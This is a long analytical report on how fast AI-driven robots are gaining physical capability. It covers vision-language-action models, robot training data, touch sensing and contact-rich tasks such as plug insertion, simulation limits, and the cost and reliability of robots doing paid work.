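Converting a rating into a completion rate requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the published numbers imply one. Going from finishing one task in ten to finishing nine in ten raises the odds of finishing from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. A year of five-week doublings would multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by about 1,350. If the odds of finishing a task rose by the same factor, the model would go from finishing one task in ten to finishing over 99% of them. The projection of nine in ten is lower, and is consistent with each doubling in the odds of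 outscoring a rival multiplying the odds of finishing by about 1.5. The same factor gives a completion rate of roughly a quarter at the slower pace, where a year contains only 2.4 doublings.

(Playground also projects that each completed task will become about nine times cheaper and quicker. That follows from the success rate alone, since a system that succeeds nine times as often wastes far fewer attempts.)

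The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long the fast pace lasts. That pace might end if the laboratories have had a single jump from robot data. If it ended after three more months and the doubling time returned to five months, the year would contain about 4.4 doublings instead of 10.4. By the same arithmetic, the top system would finish about 42% of the hardest tasks.

Even that figure assumes that success on the hardest tasks will rise at the same rate as the ratings. Those tasks may share an obstacle that the ratings barely reflect, such as the contact forces involved in inserting a plug. A model could then keep extending its ratings lead over its rivals without completing many more of those tasks.

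## Models trained on robot data

General models overtook dedicated robot models on several benchmarks in autumn 2026, but most robots from the recent investment boom run on models trained to output movement. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design of these models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023.

### From choosing skills to choosing movements

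Google's earlier system, SayCan, handled language and movement separately. The robot had a library of short skills, such as picking up a sponge. At each step, a language model estimated how useful each skill would be next, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

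If someone asks for an apple and none is in view, the language model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3. If the robot's chances of success at these actions are 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying each probability by the matching chance of success gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, SayCan planned 84% of them correctly and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly but completed only 60%.

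A better language model helped a robot complete more instructions, but unreliable physical skills limited the benefit. When Ahn and colleagues replaced FLAN with the larger PaLM in their robot system, SayCan, incorrect plans fell from 30% to 16% and failed instructions from 39% to 26%. After they added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the drawer skills often failed.

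*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters to write robot movements as text, so that one model both interpreted images and controlled the robot. Each command was a string of eight whole numbers. Six specified how far to shift and rotate the gripper, one how far to open it, and one whether the task was finished. After the robot carried out a command, the model received a new image and wrote the next command.

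RT-2 was trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by teleoperating 13 robots over 17 months. It did about as well as its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, on familiar tasks, and about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in any robot demonstration.

RT-2 gained knowledge of what things are from web data, but it did not learn new ways of moving. Brohan and colleagues found that its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations it was trained on. It was also slow, with the largest version issuing one to three commands a second and a version with 5 billion parameters issuing about five.

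### How current models produce movement

Current vision-language-action models (VLAs) keep RT-2's basic idea but usually produce movements in bursts. Developers build and run one roughly like this:

1. They start with a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the web.
2. They attach an action module, a smaller network that turns the model's internal representation of the scene into motor commands.
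3. They collect demonstrations, each of which pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that the operator made.
4. They train the system to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction.
5. On the robot, the system takes in new images, outputs a burst of movement, and repeats.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action module, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

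A fairly slow network can control a fast machine if it outputs commands in bursts. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Google model controls a humanoid in bursts of 1.6 seconds. A robot that needs 50 commands a second would get 80 from each burst, so the model would have to run less than once a second. But the model can't react to anything new until the burst ends. In *CLIFT*, a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the humanoid balanced in the meantime.

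Another family of policies, called world-action models, builds on models that predict video. A VLA learns which movement followed a given image, while a world-action model also learns how the scene will change. It can learn what happens when someone pulls a drawer from ordinary video, without any record of motor commands, but it still needs some robot data to connect those changes to the robot's motors. Generating video also takes time, and researchers are debating how much of it a robot needs. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) cites one paper on whether these models have to generate video of the future while acting, and another on whether editing a single image would be enough.

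The two designs are already merging. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can accept as input an image of how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and a small video-trained model can generate that image.

### The Robot Olympics

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at them that December. The attempt is a better test than most company demonstrations because someone outside the company chose the tasks. The company fine-tuned its existing model, π0.6, on new demonstrations of each task, using less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks.

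| Event | Hardest task completed | Medal | Why not gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold | |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver | Gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Use a key | Gold | |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver | Could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet hands | Wash a greasy pan | Gold | |

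The results were less dependable than the medals make them look. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task, so the results count as demonstrations under the milestones used earlier.

Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without π0.6's earlier training on robot data. This model never succeeded, and averaged 9% progress. The company concluded that large-scale training on robot data was essential. That was true for a small model with a few hours of demonstrations. But GPT-6 Astra has since performed some physical tasks without any demonstrations, although OpenAI may have trained it on robot data beforehand.

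### The strongest systems of 2026

By April 2026 Physical Intelligence was reporting some success without new demonstrations. In *π0.7* (2026), a pair of heavy industrial arms folded laundry, although the company had collected laundry data only on a much smaller robot. The model succeeded as often as expert operators who were trying the job on those arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, which makes the comparison demanding, but they would presumably have improved with practice.

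Figure has tested its humanoid in more realistic conditions. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reported in October that the company's Helix 2.5 model had tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes where it had never collected data. It finished the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on recordings of human activity. Nobody outside the company ran the test, but it counted only complete tasks in unfamiliar homes, which is close to what a forecaster would want to measure.

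Google DeepMind's progress has been quick too. In July, Constantin (2026) found in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's whole body but still lagged in dexterity. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for an earlier model. Success at taking down a hanging mug rose from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

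In the headline result, a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and notes that Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials or the pace of the line. The figure also depends on what counts as one success. If each bracket counts separately, a container of ten would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time.

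Skild AI has published less that is useful for forecasting. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that Skild's model practised football for more than 140 simulated years and then played against people on a physical humanoid. The company says the model sets every joint angle 50 times a second, much faster than RT-2. But football is mostly balance and footwork, and the announcement doesn't show that the model got any better at commercial work.

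### The 100,000-year gap

All these developers want more data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data in August 2025 amounted to about one year. Goldberg notes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

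The rate of data collection is rising, so that date isn't a forecast. Starting from one year's worth, the stock of robot data would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five years if it grew tenfold every year. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), published in July, already uses over 100,000 hours of real-world movement data, or more than 11 years' worth.

The size of the gap also depends on how data is measured. Goldberg uses the time a person would take to read or watch it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared amounts of information instead and concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. By that measure, a child takes in as much as a language model in about a month. LeCun's comparison probably overstates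 the value of vision, since one moment looks much like the next, but when two experts' measures differ this much, a forecaster can't use them to estimate how many hours of data a robot needs.

Robot data could come from four main sources, and each of them lacks something:

| Source | Amount | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About 1 year in the largest set reported by August 2025 | Variety, because it is slow and expensive to collect |
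| Video of people | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Motor commands, and precise movements in three dimensions |
| Simulation | Over 140 years for Skild's football alone | Accurate friction and contact, which matter most for hands |
| Working robots | 22 years from Ambi Robotics' package sorters | Variety, because each fleet repeats a narrow job |

Video is growing fastest. More than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's collection, adding about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 350,000 hours a week. At that pace, about 2,100 years of video a year, Figure would need almost 50 years to reach Goldberg's total. The recordings also contain little information about touch, and they show human hands, which don't move like the robot's. Dyna Robotics (2026) says that it trained its DYNA-2 world-action model on over a million hours of first-person human video, and OpenAI has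 reportedly bought far more.

Goldberg favours first building a robot that does one job well enough to sell, using conventional engineering alongside AI, and then using the data from that job to teach it a similar one. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years, and their data helped the company move from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he is partly arguing for its business. Ambi's example also shows that a large quantity of data isn't enough, since 22 years' worth of package sorting has not produced a robot that can do laundry. General-purpose robots would collect the varied data that is missing, but nobody can deploy them until they work.

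### Whether more data reliably helps

Language model developers can plan years ahead because of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it gets more data, computing power or parameters. These are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion.

*Teach and Grow* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found improvements resembling power laws across many robot-learning studies. In large experiments, demonstrations with new objects and surroundings often helped more than further demonstrations of the same situation. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fitted a law in which a demonstration helps less each time the model trains on it, and this law closely predicted the model's error on new data.

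These scaling laws mostly forecast how accurately a model predicts an operator's next movement, which is easier to measure than whether the robot finishes the job. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also tested planning, using a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. As the model's predictions improved with scale, so did the plans based on them. The paper cautions that a rising trend alone doesn't show how much the next increase in scale will help, or whether returns are already shrinking. Figure has reported such a trend, with performance improving consistently as it collected more data.

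A company's claim to have found a scaling law is of little use without the exponent, which determines how much more data it needs to reach a given failure rate. Suppose Figure wants to cut Helix 2.5's failure rate from 44% to 1%. If each tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, Figure would need nearly 300,000 times as much data. If each tenfold increase cut the failure rate to a tenth, it would need 44 times as much. Figure might manage a 44-fold increase within a few years, but not a 300,000-fold one.

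Training on more varied data may not make a robot more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) separates scaling for breadth, which lets a robot handle more objects and places, from scaling for depth, which lets it do one task more precisely. The paper finds that most research has pursued breadth, and it treats the two as largely independent. A robot trained in ten thousand kitchens might therefore recognise every kind of socket but still miss when inserting a plug.

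### Whether better starting models need fewer demonstrations

Previous robot experience reduces the number of new demonstrations a robot needs. In the Robot Olympics, the success rate was 52% with this experience and 0% without it. Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as its predecessor for a comparable behaviour.

π0.7 could also learn from spoken advice. Asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it did part of the job and stopped. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could do the task by itself with no new teleoperation. The researchers searched the training data and found only two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset.

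Most commercial users still have to collect demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a service in which customers record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days, one customer's robot could smooth the edges of small parts used in its own assembly. Four days per task is quick for a factory that will repeat the task for years, but slow for a home, which contains hundreds of tasks.

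There is much less evidence that a more intelligent general model reduces the need for demonstrations, which is the question that matters most for the conversion lag. RT-2 offers some evidence, since a model that started without web training did very badly, and the 55-billion-parameter version handled unfamiliar situations better than the 5-billion-parameter one. But π0.7 is built on a language model of only 4 billion parameters, and Physical Intelligence credits its progress mainly to how it trained the model. Most of the recent gains in VLAs therefore seem to come from robot and human data, and would have happened even if the leading language models had not improved.

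### One model or two

Many developers now divide the work between a large model that plans and a smaller one that controls the robot's movements. Google does this at Mercedes-Benz, where one model keeps track of the overall job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls the arms and hands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists understanding video, using other software and coordinating several robots as the planning model's strengths.

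Speed is the best reason to expect this arrangement to last. Even if the general models that Berman and colleagues tested became ten times faster, they would only roughly match RT-2's speed, which is enough for a slow-moving arm but far too slow to keep a humanoid upright. Relying on a distant data centre is also a weakness. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers had trouble with their network connections, and a robot carrying a hot pan can't wait for the connection to return.

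The two kinds of model also complement each other. On the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and the π0.5 VLA together succeeded far more often than either did alone within the standard time limit.

The history of RT-2 suggests the opposite. Google's previous system used a large model to write instructions in English and a small one to turn them into movement. Lee explains that the RT-2 team removed the small model and trained the large one to control the robot. An instruction such as "wipe the pan" leaves out how hard to press and when to change direction, and Physical Intelligence itself argues that people can't put such skills into words. Using language to pass instructions between two models may therefore lose the information most needed to control the robot's movements.

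General models have also begun to do the small model's work. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated a robot's base, torso and arms to throw away rubbish, take a cup from a cabinet, and open a door and go through it. It specified target positions and still needed a fast layer of software to calculate the arm movements, but that layer did not need training on demonstrations of those tasks.

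A fast layer will probably remain, at least for balance and contact. It is less certain whether that layer will need a lot of its own robot data. Brohan and colleagues suggested distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller, faster one to imitate it. If that works for movement, a laboratory with a good general model could produce the fast model too, and robots would improve almost as quickly as language models. If it doesn't, better general models will mostly improve planning, and robots will have the same trouble SayCan had with drawers.

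A laboratory could help decide between these possibilities by building two VLAs with the same robot data, one from a leading general model and one from a 4-billion-parameter model, and counting how many demonstrations each needs to learn a new task. If the first needed a tenth as many as the second, a forecaster should shorten the expected lag considerably.

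## Touch, hands and physical contact

A robot can release a block a centimetre off target and still get it into a bowl, but an error of one millimetre can be enough to stop it inserting a plug. Inserting a plug is a contact-rich task, one that depends on the forces between touching objects. Robots that rely on cameras have long been bad at such tasks, but that is changing quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed with every plug in the physical trials described earlier, but by November another team had the same model inserting most kinds of connector after giving it force readings and a controller that yields on contact.

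### Inserting a plug

Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, measured the force at a robot's wrist as it inserted a plug. A successful attempt has four stages:

1. Approach: the plug is in the air, and the force is zero.
2. Search: the plug touches the socket, and the force rises while the robot slides it around to find the opening.
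3. Entry: the pins slip in, and the force falls almost to zero.
4. Seating: the plug reaches the end of the socket, and the force rises sharply.

A robot plugging in a connector can rely on cameras to bring the plug close to the socket. While it searches for the holes, the gripper and plug block the view, and the remaining error is often less than a millimetre, so the images look much alike. *ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies industrial connectors with gaps of only tens of microns, about the width of a hair.

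Friction isn't visible in a camera image. It resists a sideways push up to a certain fraction of the force that presses the surfaces together. If that fraction is 0.3 and a robot presses a plug against a socket with 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two litres of water), the plug won't slide until something pushes it sideways with 6 newtons. If the robot presses with only 2 newtons, a sideways push of 0.6 newtons is enough, though the two situations can look identical in a photograph.

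Force readings need interpreting too. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that an Ethernet plug has a springy latch and needs a sustained push, so a rising force can mean either that the plug is going in or that it has jammed. In the tests in *VecTile* (2026), the earth pin of a British plug, which is longer than the other pins, apparently touched first and twisted the plug in the gripper, where the cameras couldn't see.

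*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that contact can change within tens of milliseconds, while a general model takes seconds to make each decision. In the meantime, an arm holding a commanded position behaves like a spring. At a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a socket 2 mm closer than expected produces a force of 40 newtons before the model receives another image. At 1 newton per millimetre, the same error produces 2 newtons.

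Engineers have known for over 40 years how to make a robot arm act like a soft spring in one direction and a stiff one in another. In an example from Quanta Magazine, an arm that writes on a whiteboard can be soft towards the board and stiff along it. But someone has to know the task well enough to choose the settings. Another solution is to move slowly, which is partly why robots take so long over delicate work.

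Parés-Morlans and colleagues found that VLAs fail at insertion in two ways. Sometimes the policy can't make small enough corrections and presses the plug against the rim. Other times the plug enters, but the policy stops before pushing it all the way in. Across five contact tasks, the π0.5 model succeeded in 39% of attempts. Training that put more emphasis on small corrections raised this to 56% without new data or sensors, and adding wrist-force readings raised it to 66%. The change in training therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

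### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argued in September 2025 that advances in AI software will take a long time to become physical capability. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* responded to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on video of people using their hands.

Supporters of that plan point out that neural networks learned speech, images and text from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers first put that data into a suitable form, using existing methods for recording sounds, pictures and words and reproducing them elsewhere. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. If dexterity depends on touch, a video of hands leaves out much of what a robot needs to learn.

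There is good evidence that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to shape and texture, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

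The woman in the experiment could still light the match without touch, though more slowly and less surely. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth buying. She had also learned the task before losing her sense of touch, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start. One reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work requires, and that nobody without touch can pick the right object out of a bag without looking.

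Brooks also quotes Benjie Holson, who designed the Robot Olympics, on why some contact tasks are easier than others. Folding a towel takes little force and only a simple pinch, and errors of one to three centimetres do no harm. This helps explain why robots could fold laundry before they could reliably insert a plug.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. (Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked why it doesn't build humanoids.) In replies to readers, however, Brooks objected only to learning from ordinary cameras alone, not to adding other sensors. A robot that succeeded with force sensors would therefore be consistent with the argument about touch, but it would make the ten-year delay less likely.

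### Three replies

One reply is that robots may need only cameras and a force sensor at the wrist. In tests by Xing and colleagues, success rates ranged from 40.0% to 70.4% with vision alone and from 87.4% to 93.2% with wrist force added. Fingertip touch raised them to between 95.8% and 100%. The wrist sensor provided most of the gain, but the remaining failures would matter in a factory. A wrist sensor also measures only the total force, so it can't show which finger an object is slipping from.

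Touch data may be easier to collect than Brooks implies, at least for one task at a time. Xing and colleagues' robot recorded its own demonstrations. It started at a known offset from the correct position, pressed until it detected contact, and slid towards that position. A hundred demonstrations for each of three connectors were enough. Chen and colleagues used about 160 per task, recorded by an operator who could feel the forces. Neither result shows how much touch data a robot would need to learn thousands of tasks.

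Another reply is that a robot need not copy the human hand. People farm, weld and work in construction using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. A machine can also have a tool bolted straight to its arm, and automatic screwdriving stations detect a crooked screw from the twisting force. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that humanoids are rarely the right choice, and that a wheeled robot is better for just moving a block. This reply is strongest in factories, where the owner can redesign the job, whereas a household won't redesign how it does laundry. Even in factories, people assemble most wiring harnesses by hand because loose cables move unpredictably.

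The third reply is that most hand movements are brief, so robots can learn them by mass trial and error. If an arm needs ten seconds to attempt a grasp and reset, a hundred arms can make 36,000 attempts an hour. This is easier for tasks that can be quickly reset, such as inserting a plug, than for tasks that can't be undone, such as peeling a carrot.

The hands may also wear out first. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a durability test in which a hand's silicone fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps and sensor wires snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. At 360 grasps an hour, those fingertips would last about 6 to 11 hours.

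### Robot hands and touch sensors

A hand's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A simple gripper has one, because its fingers only open and close. Experts largely agree that human-level dexterity needs about 20, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). In the *GR-Dexter Technical Report*'s 2025 survey, most commercial hands had about six motor-driven degrees of freedom, and only a few had more than 12. Some newer hands reach 20, including one with 22, plus three in the forearm, described in The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*.

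Joint count can be a misleading measure of a robot hand's dexterity. The Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a research hand, has 19 joints but only one motor, and its designers didn't intend it to move an object within its grip. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, nobody outside the manufacturers measured the prices, forces or degrees of freedom in its tables.

Strong motors are hard to fit inside fingers, so some designers put them in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons. This makes the fingers' exact positions harder to determine, and in one tendon-driven hand the error was several degrees. A three-degree error at the base of an 8 cm finger puts the fingertip about 4 mm from its expected position. Rigid linkages can be more durable than tendons and transmit forces more clearly.

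Prices of robot hands and touch sensors have fallen sharply. People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026) reports that imported hands once cost over a million yuan (about $150,000), while Chinese models now sell for under 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). Touch sensors that used to cost over 100,000 yuan now start at 199 yuan (about $30). The cheapest hands probably aren't the most capable, but good research hands are also becoming affordable. *MIDAS Hand* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design with 13 motor-driven degrees of freedom and 283 touch points, whose parts cost less than $3,000.

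Durability is a bigger obstacle to deployment than price. People's Daily reports a lifespan of over a million cycles for Chinese robot hands. The same article describes robots with five-fingered hands that sort over 1,500 parcels an hour. At that rate, and with one cycle per parcel, a hand would reach a million cycles in about four weeks of continuous work.

Touch sensors use several technologies. 数智前线's *机器人补上“最后一厘米”，触觉的战争打响了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the main weaknesses of each:

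| How the sensor works | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure changes its electrical resistance | Cheap and easy to mass-produce | Usually measures only force straight into the surface; readings drift as it warms up |
| Pressure changes its capacitance | Sensitive, with low power use | Prone to electrical interference |
| Pressure moves a small magnet | Measures sideways forces too | Can't handle magnetic objects |
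| A camera films a soft pad from behind | Finest detail | Bulky and expensive; the pad changes after hundreds or thousands of uses |

A touch sensor that can't measure sideways forces would probably miss the twist from a British plug's earth pin. *VecTile* describes a sensor that can measure them and costs under $4 in materials, so this limitation needn't be expensive to fix.

### What software can fix

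In an older post, Brooks listed five areas in which robot hands needed progress. Two were software problems: adjusting a grasp in response to sensor readings, and learning from images how to prepare for a grasp. The other three were cheap mechanisms, durable skin and long-lasting sensors.

Software for using touch data has improved a lot. Chen and colleagues trained policies on the same demonstrations to insert keys, plugs and connectors. Vision-only policies succeeded 10% to 19% of the time, and adding touch readings as one more input raised success to 46%. Their own method reached 90.7% with the same touch sensor by treating slow changes in force separately from sudden ones and using the sudden ones to correct the next quarter of a second of movement.

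Shan and colleagues tested their system on four simulated contact tasks, removing one part at a time to see which mattered. With the full system, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time. Success fell to 42.5% without written instructions on how to do each task and interpret contact, and to 62.5% without the fast, yielding controller. It fell only to 82.5% when the force readings were hidden from the model but still used by the controller, so the controller evidently handled much of the contact itself.

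Better software can't repair worn fingertips or snapped wires, and it can't make a gripper narrower. Physical Intelligence missed a gold medal in the Robot Olympics because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve. Software also can't add a sense of touch to a hand sold without one. A sensor company told 数智前线 that the share of robot hands with touch sensors rose from about 20% in early 2025 to about 60% by year's end. A software breakthrough in touch would therefore probably reach new robots sooner than old ones.

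### Why simulators struggle with contact

A simulator divides time into short steps and calculates where everything will be at each one. That works well for a ball in flight, because the forces on it change smoothly. When two hard objects collide, the force can jump from nothing to its peak within a single step. Many simulators therefore let objects overlap slightly, then push them apart as springs would. Stiffer springs are more realistic but need shorter steps, which take more computing. An overlap of a tenth of a millimetre can determine whether a plug fits into a tight socket, though it hardly matters under a robot's foot.

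Friction is hard to simulate because it depends on dust, moisture and wear, while a simulator often represents it with one or two numbers. Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate because they have so many moving parts. The position and orientation of a rigid block can be described with six numbers, but a shirt modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000, and the software must also check whether any fold is touching another. Developers can use a coarser model to save time, but then the simulated shirt folds differently from a real one.

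A policy trained in a simulator learns to exploit the physics in that simulator. Developers often vary the friction randomly during training so that the policy can handle different surfaces, which has worked well for walking. But varying friction can't teach a robot to handle a force that the simulator leaves out. Shan and colleagues had to add such a force to a standard peg-insertion task, so that the peg would go deeper than 3 mm only under a steady push of more than 15 newtons, as many real connectors require. A policy trained on the original task would have no reason to learn that push. Even with 50 demonstrations of the harder version, none of the VLAs they trained succeeded more than twice in ten attempts.

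Developers still use simulation for touch because the alternatives are difficult too. According to 数智前线, Mu Yao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to build touch datasets with several institutions but turned to simulators after repeated disappointments.

### Contact tasks that robots now manage

In September 2026, Huazhe Xu reported that GPT-6 Astra could pick up chopsticks but couldn't yet use them to move things, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu called complex physical contact the "last stronghold" of companies that make dedicated robot models, according to *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026). By November, the same model had stacked cubes in ten out of ten attempts in tests by Shan and colleagues. It also completed several harder tasks by following written instructions, with no demonstrations or further training. The table shows recent results on physical robots.

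| Task | Result | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting 15 types of connector | 136 of 150 | November 2026 | Shan and colleagues |
| Wiping a whiteboard, writing, peeling vegetables, pivoting objects | 40 of 40 | November 2026 | Shan and colleagues |
| Inserting keys, plugs, USB and Ethernet connectors | 136 of 150 | October 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Inserting pegs with 0.1 mm of clearance | 40 of 50 | October 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
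| Removing shrimp heads | 95% (company figure) | September 2026 | 数智前线 |

(The two totals of 136 are a coincidence.)

Shan and colleagues tested a robot plugging three connectors into a real PC, with different lighting and socket positions, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. One of their two robot arms had no touch sensors and estimated forces from its joints, yet it inserted a USB plug in all ten attempts. This supports the view that many insertion tasks don't need humanlike skin.

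In the tests, each attempt began with the connector already in the gripper and the socket in view, so the robot didn't have to find the plug, pick it up or turn it the right way round. The tightest and smallest connectors went in only 78% of the time. An average insertion took more than six minutes, about 90% of it spent on the model's reasoning and observations. The model inserted a power plug in 96 seconds when it ran in a faster mode with memory of its earlier attempts.

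## Speed, cost and reliability in paid work

A robot that takes six minutes to insert a plug may pass a benchmark, but no factory will pay for it if a worker can do the job in a few seconds. Benchmarks also mostly count successes, while an employer pays for the failed attempts too, along with the damage they cause and the person who stands by to help.

### Cost per completed task

Cost per completed task is the total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes. Playground reports that in November 2026 the best language model needed about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees for each success on the hardest physical tasks in RoboDojo-RC. It succeeded about one time in ten, so each attempt took about three minutes and cost about $11.50, if failures took as long and cost as much as successes.

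The simulated version of the benchmark allows at most 76 seconds of movement, so this estimate assumes a person needs one minute. At $30 an hour, that minute costs 50 cents, and the robot's cost would have to halve almost eight times to match it. It would have to fall further where wages are lower. Leitech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, puts the cost of two electronics workers at about 140,000 yuan a year, or roughly $5 an hour each.

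| Person's time and hourly cost | Cost of the person's labour | Halvings needed from $115 | Halvings needed from $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at $30 | $2.50 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 minute at $30 | $0.50 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 minute at $5 | $0.08 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The $12 in the last column is Playground's projection for a year later, if the pace since September holds. The whole reduction comes from fewer failures, which can't keep lowering the cost for long. Even if a model never failed, each attempt would cost $11.50, 23 times the cost of a minute of the American worker's time, so further savings have to come from cheaper attempts.

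The robot itself adds little to the cost. A $30,000 machine that works 20 hours a day for three years costs about $1.40 an hour, or 70 cents for the half hour.

### Cutting the delay and the fees

Faster inference (running the same model on quicker chips or better software) shortens the wait before each movement. The model accounted for about 90% of the time in Shan and colleagues' six-minute plug insertions. If it ran ten times faster, each insertion would take about 68 seconds. More than half of that would be the arm's own movement, so speeding up the model further would help much less. Faster inference also doesn't necessarily reduce the fees, since a provider may charge more for it.

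A model can save time and money by writing code once and reusing it, as the models did in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test. Suppose a program costs $1,000 to develop and then does the job without further help. Over 10,000 repetitions, the development cost is 10 cents per repetition. A factory station that handles 310 items an hour would reach 10,000 in about 32 hours, but a household that needs the job done once a day would take 27 years. Factories therefore benefit more from reusable code, unless many households can share the same program.

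In distillation, developers let a large model attempt a task many times, keep the successful attempts, and train a small model to produce the same movements from the same camera images. The small model can then run on the robot, with no network delay and no fee per attempt. But at $115 a success, a thousand demonstrations of the hardest tasks would cost $115,000. A teleoperator who earns $30 an hour and needs five minutes per demonstration could record a thousand for $2,500. The large model becomes the cheaper source of demonstrations once a success costs less than $2.50, which may already be true of easy tasks.

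The last remedy is to let a policy on the robot handle fast control, so that the general model only chooses goals and corrects mistakes. Legged robots need this because they require about 83 commands a second, but for arms it mainly saves money. A model that makes 20 decisions per task instead of 200 costs about a tenth as much if each decision takes the same amount of reasoning.

That tenfold saving would provide 3.3 of the 4.6 halvings still needed after Playground's projected year, and a fall of about 60% in the price of each decision would provide the rest. Neither needs a scientific breakthrough, so model fees seem unlikely to limit the use of robots for long once the models succeed reliably.

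### Reliability over many steps

Most useful jobs have many steps, and one failed step can ruin the whole job. Loading five dishes takes 20 steps if a robot has to find, grasp, carry and place each dish. If the steps fail independently and the robot can't recover, its chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
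|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
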